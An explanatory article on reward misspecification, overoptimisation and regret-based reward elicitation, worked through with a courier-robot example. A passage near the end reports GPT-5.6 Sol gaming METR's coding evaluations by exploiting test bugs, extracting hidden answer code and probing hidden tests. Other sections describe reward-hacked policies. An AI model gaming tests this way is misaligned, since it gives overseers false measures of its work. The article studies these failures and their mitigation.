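# Eliciting a reward function before optimising it: regret, human feedback and reward misspecification

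## Reward functions and how they come to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make sequences of decisions, such as steering a vehicle through traffic or setting a diabetic patient's insulin doses. A designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each possible state, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the largest total reward. The algorithm has no other information about what the designer wants. If the reward function omits something important or gives it the wrong weight, the algorithm can produce behaviour that scores well but that the designer doesn't want.

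One proposed remedy is reward elicitation, in which the system asks its user about the reward before optimising. It picks questions whose answers could affect what it does, and stops once the remaining uncertainty could cause only a small loss. Earlier research had applied this method to one-off decisions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extended it to systems that act over many steps.

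### States, actions and value

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, which describes a task by a set of states, a set of actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later count for γ times as much as the same reward now.

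A policy is a rule that says what the system does in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that it can expect to collect. If a is the action that the policy takes in state s, then

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for acting there plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20.

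Regan and Boutilier also write value in another form, which turns out to be more useful for elicitation. The visitation frequency f(s, a) measures how often a policy is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted like later rewards. From a given starting point, the value of the policy is then

V = Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a),

with the sum over all pairs of state and action. The frequencies depend on the policy and on how the world works, while the rewards depend on the user. Anyone who has a model of the task can therefore compute the frequencies without knowing what the user wants, and can see which of the unknown rewards matter. If a policy takes some action with frequency 3, an error of 2 in the reward for that action shifts the policy's value by 6. An error in the reward for an action that the policy never takes does not shift its value at all.

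### A courier robot and three routes

One example is a courier robot that carries parcels past a garden. Its reward is the number of minutes it saves minus w for each flower bed it destroys. The weight w is the number of minutes that one bed is worth to the user, and at the start it is known only to lie between 0 and 40. Trips are short, so the reward is not discounted. The robot can go straight across the garden, along its edge, or the long way round.

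| Route | Minutes saved | Beds destroyed, on average | Value | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 10 | 1 | 10 − w | 10 | −30 |
| Along the edge | 6 | 0.2 | 6 − 0.2w | 6 | −2 |
| Long way round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.2 is a visitation frequency, meaning the robot flattens a bed on one in five trips along the edge. Going across is best when w is below 5, the edge is best from 5 to 30, and the long way round is best above 30.

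A designer who forgets about the flowers has in effect set w to 0, so the robot goes across. If the user's true w is 40, that trip has a value of −30, while the long way round has a value of 0. Decision theorists call this loss of 30 regret, which is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one.

### Where reward functions come from

In most reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, typically as a weighted sum of a few measurable features, as in the courier's case.

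Another approach fits the reward to human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what the system did, and say which they prefer. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to predict these preferences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises a policy against the reward model. In the online version, described by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, the new policy then runs in the environment, people compare the trajectories it produces, the reward model learns from the new comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

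To get from comparisons to numbers, RLHF needs an assumption about how a person's preferences depend on the reward. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the usual form. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

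P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the totals. Suppose that one minute counts as one unit of reward and that the user compares a trip across the garden, worth 10 − w, with a trip the long way round, worth 0. At w = 10 the model predicts that the user is equally likely to prefer either trip. At w = 12 the difference is 2, and the model predicts that the user will prefer the long way about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over the choices people made (the cross-entropy loss).

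Elicitation differs in that each question depends on what the system already knows. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a reward parameter is at least a stated number. For the courier, either answer to "Is a flower bed worth at least 20 minutes?" halves the possible range of w. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, do something similar with comparisons. They start from a region containing every possible combination of weights, and repeatedly construct two hypothetical trajectories so that either answer removes about half of the remaining region. In theory, the number of questions then grows only slightly faster than the number of weights, but they have not yet tried the procedure on people.

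Fitting and eliciting a reward function overlap, since many RLHF systems also choose to ask about the pairs on which their reward models disagree most. But a typical RLHF system ends up optimising a single fitted reward function, whereas Regan and Boutilier keep the whole set of reward functions consistent with the answers and use it to decide what to ask and when to stop asking.

### What counts as a wrong reward

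The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the user wants, assuming one exists. A proxy reward is the function the system optimises instead, whether a designer wrote it or a reward model learned it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a proxy misspecified if the best policy under the proxy collects less true reward than the best policy under the true reward. A proxy can therefore differ from the true reward without being misspecified.

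Not every error in the numbers meets this definition. If the user's w is 3, forgetting the flowers raises the apparent value of a trip across from 7 to 10, but across is the best route either way. Doubling every reward is harmless too. Whether a reward is wrong also depends on the environment. The careless designer's reward works perfectly in a park without flower beds, and fails only when someone moves the robot to a garden. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider this normal. Designers make sure that the reward works in the training situations they think of, but the system later meets situations they did not think of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a system should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, not as a definition of it.

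Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why people find rewards hard to specify. One is that they have to turn their preferences into exact numbers. People who can easily say which of two outcomes they prefer find it extremely difficult to say by how much. The courier's user may be sure that a bed is worth more than a few minutes but have no idea whether it is worth 12 or 25. Here the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of route, because the edge is best at both figures. Elicitation relies on the fact that a rough idea of the reward is often enough to find a good policy.

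A reward function also needs a number for every pair of state and action. One of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, in which two servers share three units of computing resource, has 90 states and 10 actions, and so 900 pairs. Designers usually reduce the work by scoring a handful of features, but they may leave out one that matters. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what the reward for a self-driving car might have to include: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. If the reward function omits one of these, as the earlier one omitted the flower beds, the car's score is the same however badly it does on that count.

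Finally, people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A state may seem good because it leads to other good states. Someone who gives it a high reward for that reason counts the benefit twice, since the value calculation already includes the rewards of those later states. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their method does not deal with this.

### Trial and error

In practice, designers write a reward function, train a system on it, watch what the system does, and adjust the reward function. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by this kind of trial and error. Knox and colleagues also reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, and all 8 that described their reward design process had used trial and error.

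Knox and colleagues drew up eight sanity checks for reward functions. One is that when people agree that one drive is better than another, the reward function should rank the two the same way. Most, and in some cases all, of the reward functions in the driving papers failed the tests in the first three checks. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded the car for driving in a particular manner as well as for good outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

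Booth and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many time steps as possible without hunger, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, which consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. However, 97% of participants added further incentives, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task.

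Many of the faulty functions worked in some layouts of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for having neither need. When the food is far away, the best policy under those rewards is to stay hungry but not thirsty indefinitely. The researchers attributed such mistakes mainly to confusing reward with value. Participants spent an hour on a toy problem rather than months on a real one, but the toy problem was also far easier, and a correct reward function was readily available.

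Watching the trained system does not reliably expose a bad reward either, because its behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order). A designer who adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well may have found one that works only with that algorithm and those settings.

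Better feedback helps designers to a limited extent. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander so that the reward agreed with an expert's preferences between video clips. Five saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip, while the other six also saw a score for how well their reward's ranking matched the expert's. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials, compared with 63% for the second group's. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Both groups found the work laborious. Participants changed the weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

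Language models have since taken over much of this work. They write candidate reward functions as code, train a policy on each, and revise the most successful, and the results often beat human-written rewards on benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and examines the behaviour behind the scores. In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. On two tests where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Both raters had co-written the paper, and two people are too few to support fine judgements about naturalness, but these cases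 hardly required them. The benchmark was partly at fault, since a scripted policy that hopped facing backwards could earn a similar score. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automated methods can search through reward functions faster than a person can, but someone still has to supply a correct measure of success.

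A fuller description of the task does not reliably fix the problem. In a 2026 study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin, and controlling vehicles on a highway. In some trials, another model read the true reward's code and described it in detail, which is more help than any real user could give. The written rewards still often ranked trajectories very differently from the true reward, and often did no better than rewards written without any description of the objective. Learning the reward from answers to comparison questions gave closer agreement with the true reward in most cases. But those answers came from the true reward function or a language model, so the study does not show how well people would answer.

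### The argument for elicitation

That gap matters, because the difficulties that Regan and Boutilier describe cut both ways. They are a reason to distrust the rewards that people write, and they may also be a reason to distrust what people say when a system asks them about rewards. The argument for elicitation has to get past this point, among others. Set out in full, it has six premises:

1. The reward functions that AI systems optimise are often wrong.
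2. Optimisation makes the errors costly.
3. A system can represent its remaining uncertainty about the true reward, as the set of all reward functions consistent with what the user has said so far (the feasible set), and can put a bound on the loss that this uncertainty could cause.
4. A few well-chosen questions are enough to make that bound small.
5. The system can trust the user's answers.
6. Asking should come before optimising.

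If all six are true, a system should question its user first and begin to optimise only when the user could accept the worst loss still possible.

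## How an error in the reward becomes a loss after optimisation

A bigger error in the reward does not always mean a bigger loss. Suppose the courier's designer believes that a flower bed is worth 4 minutes when the user's true figure is 10. The robot goes across, which has a true value of 0, when the edge has a true value of 4, so an error of 6 loses the user 4 minutes. If the designer believes the figure is 6 when it is really 29, the error is 23, but the user loses nothing because the edge is the best route at both figures.

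A limit on the largest error in the reward limits the loss. If no reward is wrong by more than e, then no policy's value is wrong by more than e / (1 − γ). At worst, the optimiser overestimates the value of the policy it picks and underestimates the value of the best policy, each by that amount, so regret is at most 2e / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.95 and e at 0.1, that comes to 4, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 20. But the limit has to hold for every state and action, including unchecked ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

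### Average error and rare actions

Designers usually know only a learned reward model's average error on data like its training data. Suppose one action makes up 1 in 1,000 of those data, and the reward model overrates it by 1 but scores everything else correctly. The average error is 0.001. If the action's true reward is 0 and the best alternative is worth 0.9, the reward model scores the bad action at 1 and the optimiser takes it every time. Each choice loses 0.9 in true reward, which is 900 times the average error.

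Researchers call this the error-regret mismatch. Distribution shift causes it. Optimisation changes how often each action occurs, so an action that made up a thousandth of the test data becomes the only one the system takes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes more generally that a good fit to preference data guarantees little once a policy optimises the fitted reward.

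A low enough expected error guarantees a small loss if the data cover everything the system could do. If every action makes up at least a share p of the data and the expected error is ε, the error on any one action is at most ε / p. With p at 1 in 1,000, cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 would cap each error at 0.01, far too little for the bad action to overtake the good one. But p can be tiny. A language model can produce so many responses that almost none of them will ever appear in a set of comparisons.

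Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out exactly how the loss depends on coverage for language models. They start with a base model, a better policy to compare it with, and a reward model whose expected squared error on the base model's responses is ε². Their coverage coefficient C, which is higher when coverage is poorer, is the better policy's probability of giving a response divided by the base model's, averaged over the better policy's responses. If the better policy always gives a response that the base model gives once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000.

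They prove that for any method of choosing responses, and any C of at least 16 that the base model permits, there is some true reward and some reward model with error ε² for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

When C is 1,000 and ε² is 0.001, the shortfall is at least 0.25, and no amount of computation removes it. This is a worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better. Huang and colleagues also prove that a suitably cautious method keeps the shortfall within a constant multiple of √(C · ε²). If the average error is small, such a method can therefore compete with any policy whose responses the base model already gives fairly often.

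Some of the average error is harmless, since raising the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) remove this part by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, then relate the remaining error to regret. They also give a case where fitting a model to individual scores leads to bad choices, but fitting it to score differences leads to good ones.

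In tasks with many steps, even a small error in the reward can change the whole policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that earns a large reward M for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can return. The proxy also gives a small reward for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, as people tend to do when they confuse reward with value. If this reward is M/20 per step, and each round trip to the goal takes much longer than 20 steps, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state forever and never reaches the goal.

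### Rewards that leave something out

When a reward omits something, the loss can grow as optimisation continues. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes fewer than L of them. The person always prefers more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise every attribute at once. Each attribute has a minimum value.

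Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement is highest when each of those is about 7.1 and the other two are 0, for a true total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy included.

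As long as an attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor, the robot can reduce it a little to gain a little on an attribute that the proxy includes. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable.

The theorem needs two further conditions to guarantee disaster. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each extra unit of an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one attribute left out of the proxy has a sufficiently low minimum value. If both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually brings the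 person's utility down to or below any given level, however low. This is true for every choice of proxy attributes and every optimisation algorithm.

The theorem establishes that the decline happens eventually, but not when, and a robot that stops early may leave the person better off. The courier does not meet the condition about the floor, because a trip destroys at most one bed on average, and the loss from forgetting the flowers is at most 30 minutes when w is at most 40. The result applies most strongly to systems that keep optimising and can do more and more damage to something outside the proxy.

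Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the decline disappears if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level, because gains in a suitably chosen proxy are then true gains. They concede that this is hard to do when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown.

### Overoptimising a reward model

The same rise and fall appears in experiments on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the true reward changes as a system optimises a learned one. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold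 score.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the system from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as the policies diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000.

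The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The formula has its peak at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it on a new run with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance.

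Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold score, which therefore keeps rising, but at half the rate. A fall requires errors with some other pattern, such as a feature the reward model wrongly scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

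*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation can begin before training has completed one pass through the preference data.

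More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, it found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

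Their explanation treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the base policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by roughly 40%. The formula also implies that the optimisation budget K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

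Two features of this work limit what it implies for elicitation. It uses reward models instead of people as judges, and its theory assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on the rewards. In elicitation, each question depends on earlier answers, a case Aouad and colleagues leave to future research.

### When the scorer is the weak point

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a function that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. The definition excludes bad results from optimising a function that nobody would have called a reasonable proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive in the usual way. Training the cars to raise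 average speed broke the correlation and lowered the true reward.

In a milder failure, optimisation barely changes the true reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its earlier level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent frontier model from OpenAI, behaved similarly with a scorer that it encountered after training. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited, and METR counted both as cheating. In one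 task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimate of the model's ability then depended mainly on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
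|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, but the first and last rows come from the same runs, and the gap between them shows how much a scorer that accepted every exploit would have overrated the model. The evidence is limited as a case of reward misspecification because METR observed what the model did in tests, not which training reward led to it. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects the rate of cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for the model also acknowledges cases of cheating.

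### Optimising less

If strong optimisation causes the damage, designers could limit the damage by optimising less, without learning more about the reward. One proposal is the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a base policy would take. Suppose the base policy matches the data, so it takes the overrated action 1 time in 1,000. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% then picks that action 10% of the time instead of always. If the good alternative fills the rest of that 1%, the average loss falls from 0.9 to 0.09. But the quantilizer would still take the rare action only 10% of the time if it really were the best one available.

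In RLHF, developers more often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score the system could reach at a given divergence, although they warn this result may depend on their training settings.

Whether the penalty protects the true reward depends on how the errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as true utility plus an error. A distribution has light tails if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. If utility and error are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty makes true utility rise without limit, provided utility has no upper limit. If the error has heavy tails, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while staying close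 to the starting model and achieving nothing of value.

For example, suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving a response whose score is too high by a million. A new policy gives such a response once in every 10,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before. Its expected proxy reward rises by about 100, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.002. Picking the better of two ordinary responses gives a divergence of about 0.19, roughly 100 times as much.

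Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured the scores rather than the errors, and they doubt that real errors are independent of true utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Other penalties have stronger guarantees. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often two policies visit each state and action, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the frequency of rare behaviour more heavily than KL does. If this penalty is weighted heavily enough, an increase in the penalised proxy guarantees an improvement in true reward over the base policy. In their experiments on traffic, pandemic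 policy, blood glucose and RLHF, penalising differences in visitation frequencies gave higher true reward than penalising differences in actions alone.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the required penalty strength as proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the penalty must be 44% as strong as for a proxy with almost no correlation. The designer also needs some idea of r, which requires knowing something about a true reward that nobody can observe.

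Huang and colleagues face the same difficulty with their cautious method, which also uses a chi-squared penalty. Leaving out constants, their upper limit on the shortfall is

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε² / β,

where β is the strength of the penalty. The second term is the cost of staying too close to the base model, and the third is the cost of trusting the reward model too much. With C at 10 and ε² at 0.001, the best β is 0.01 and the limit is 0.3. A penalty ten times stronger or ten times weaker raises it to 1.11. Best-of-n has no separate setting for caution: a larger n finds better responses but also finds more of the reward model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues' method avoids that conflict, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows, but someone still has to choose β without knowing C or ε².

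A base policy also limits what the user can gain. Suppose the courier's base policy is always to take the long way round. A penalty strong enough to keep the robot on that route protects a user who values a flower bed at 40 minutes. A user who values it at 3 minutes gives up 7 minutes on every trip, but the guarantee does not reflect this loss because it compares the robot only with the base policy. Minimax regret compares the robot with the best policy for each possible user. Asking the user once whether a bed is worth at least 20 minutes would distinguish between these two users.

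## Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

Before the user has answered any questions, the courier's designer knows only that w lies between 0 and 40. The robot may have to deliver a parcel anyway, so it needs a rule for choosing a route without knowing w. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in the 1950s but, as they note, did not endorse.

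### Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier assume that each piece of information about the reward is a linear inequality, such as an upper limit on one of its values. The feasible set of reward functions, R, is then a bounded region with flat sides. For the courier, it is the interval from 0 to 40.

Let f stand for a policy's visitation frequencies, and r · f for its value under the reward function r. Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages:

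regret(f, r) = max over all policies g of (r · g − r · f)

MR(f, R) = max over all r in R of regret(f, r)

MMR(R) = min over all policies f of MR(f, R)

The first line gives the value lost by following f instead of the best policy g when r is the true reward. Maximum regret, in the second line, is the largest such loss under any reward function in R. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

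These definitions describe a game in which a chooser picks a policy, and an adversary who sees it picks the reward function in R that maximises the loss. The adversary is there to ensure that the result holds for every user consistent with the answers, not to describe how users behave.

If the true reward is in R and the designer's model of the environment is accurate, the chosen policy's expected value is guaranteed to be within the minimax regret of the best policy's. The model has to be accurate because the visitation frequencies come from it. One misread answer can exclude the true reward from R.

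For the courier, the designer only has to check w = 0 and w = 40. The regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner of R.

| Route | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 40 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Along the edge | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Long way round | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The edge has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best route at either end of the range. Whatever the user's w turns out to be, no other route would have been better by more than 4 minutes.

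The robot can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it goes across with probability 1/16 and along the edge otherwise, its expected regret is 3.75 at both ends of the range. Expected regret is an average over the robot's random choices, so a user with w = 40 still loses 30 whenever the robot goes across. Regan and Boutilier's definition allows randomising, since f can describe a randomised policy. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a formula for choosing between two actions when either might be better. If a could beat b by at most A, and b could beat a by at most B, randomising reduces minimax regret from the smaller of A and B to A · B / (A + B). If the long way round were closed, A would be 4 for going across and B would be 28 for the edge, and minimax regret would be 3.5 instead of 4.

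In online learning, where a system learns by acting, "regret" usually means cumulative regret, the total value lost while the system learns. A courier that made 20 trips across before discovering that w is 40 would have a cumulative regret of 600. Regan and Boutilier's regret is a possible loss, which they calculate before the robot moves. Their system can also ask about the reward for any state and action, whereas an online learner finds out only the reward for what it is currently doing. Their system therefore does not have to balance trying new actions against repeating those that already seem good.

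### Maximin and expected value

Decision theorists largely agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the hard part as choosing among the options that pass this test. All three of the courier's routes pass, and the main rules for choosing among them lead to different choices.

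| Route | Lowest value | Maximum regret | Expected value if 90% of users have w = 0 and 10% have w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −30 | 30 | 6 |
| Along the edge | −2 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Long way round | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Maximin selects the policy whose lowest possible value is highest, and most earlier work on decision processes with uncertain parameters used it. It agrees with minimax regret only in special cases, such as when the best achievable value is the same under every reward function in R, though people sometimes confuse the two. Here, under maximin, the robot takes the long way round to avoid a possible value of −2, so a user who does not care about flowers loses 10 minutes on every trip.

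Maximin can also depend on costs that the choice does not affect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example from electricity planning, where the cost of hydrogen infrastructure could determine how much generating capacity to build. In the courier example, suppose that w can only be 0 or 40, and that a user with w = 0 finds every delivery a nuisance worth 50 minutes, whichever route the robot takes. The lowest values become −40 for going across, −44 for the edge and −50 for the long way round, so maximin now sends the robot across the flower beds, even though the regrets have not changed.

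Puppe and Schlag (2006) call this focus on the worst scenario, however bad it is, a central objection to maximin. They show that the usual axioms for the rule allow ignoring a scenario if every outcome in it is worse than every outcome in the others. That would help with the nuisance example, but not when the scenarios' outcomes overlap. In a simulation by Anderson and Zachary with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret gave a slightly lower average cost than the worst-case rule (0.329 against 0.343).

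Maximising expected value requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function in R. Under the prior in the table, going across has the highest expected value, at 6 minutes compared with 5.2 for the edge, but one user in ten loses 30 minutes compared with the best route. Minimising expected regret would lead to the same choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) explains that expected regret is the expected value of always knowing the best option, minus the expected value of the option chosen. Only the second quantity depends on the choice.

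A designer with 1,000 such users could reasonably prefer to send the robot across, because this saves 800 minutes in total per round of deliveries. Someone who owes each user an acceptable result could just as reasonably prefer the edge. Expected value lets small gains for most users offset a large loss to a few, while minimax regret limits the loss to any one user.

### Computing the policy

Finding the minimax regret policy is harder when there are more than three policies to compare. Regan and Boutilier write the problem as a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints:

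minimise δ subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every r in R,

with further linear constraints to ensure that f consists of frequencies that some policy could produce. In each constraint, r and g are fixed and only f and δ vary. There are infinitely many constraints, but only those for the corners of R matter, each paired with the best policy for that reward function. This can still be far too many. With separate upper and lower limits on 50 rewards, R has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a quadrillion.

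Regan and Boutilier therefore use constraint generation, which adds constraints only as needed. A master problem finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of adversary moves, each consisting of a reward function and its best policy. A subproblem then searches all the reward functions in R for the move that causes that policy the most regret. If this regret is higher than the maximum found in the master problem, the algorithm adds the move to the list and solves the master problem again.

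Suppose the courier's list starts with w = 0, where the best route is across. The master problem selects across, which has no regret on this list. The subproblem then returns w = 40 and the long way round, against which across has a regret of 30. With both entries on the list, the master problem selects the 1/16 mixture, which has a regret of 3.75. The subproblem finds nothing that gives a larger regret, so the procedure stops after considering two values of w.

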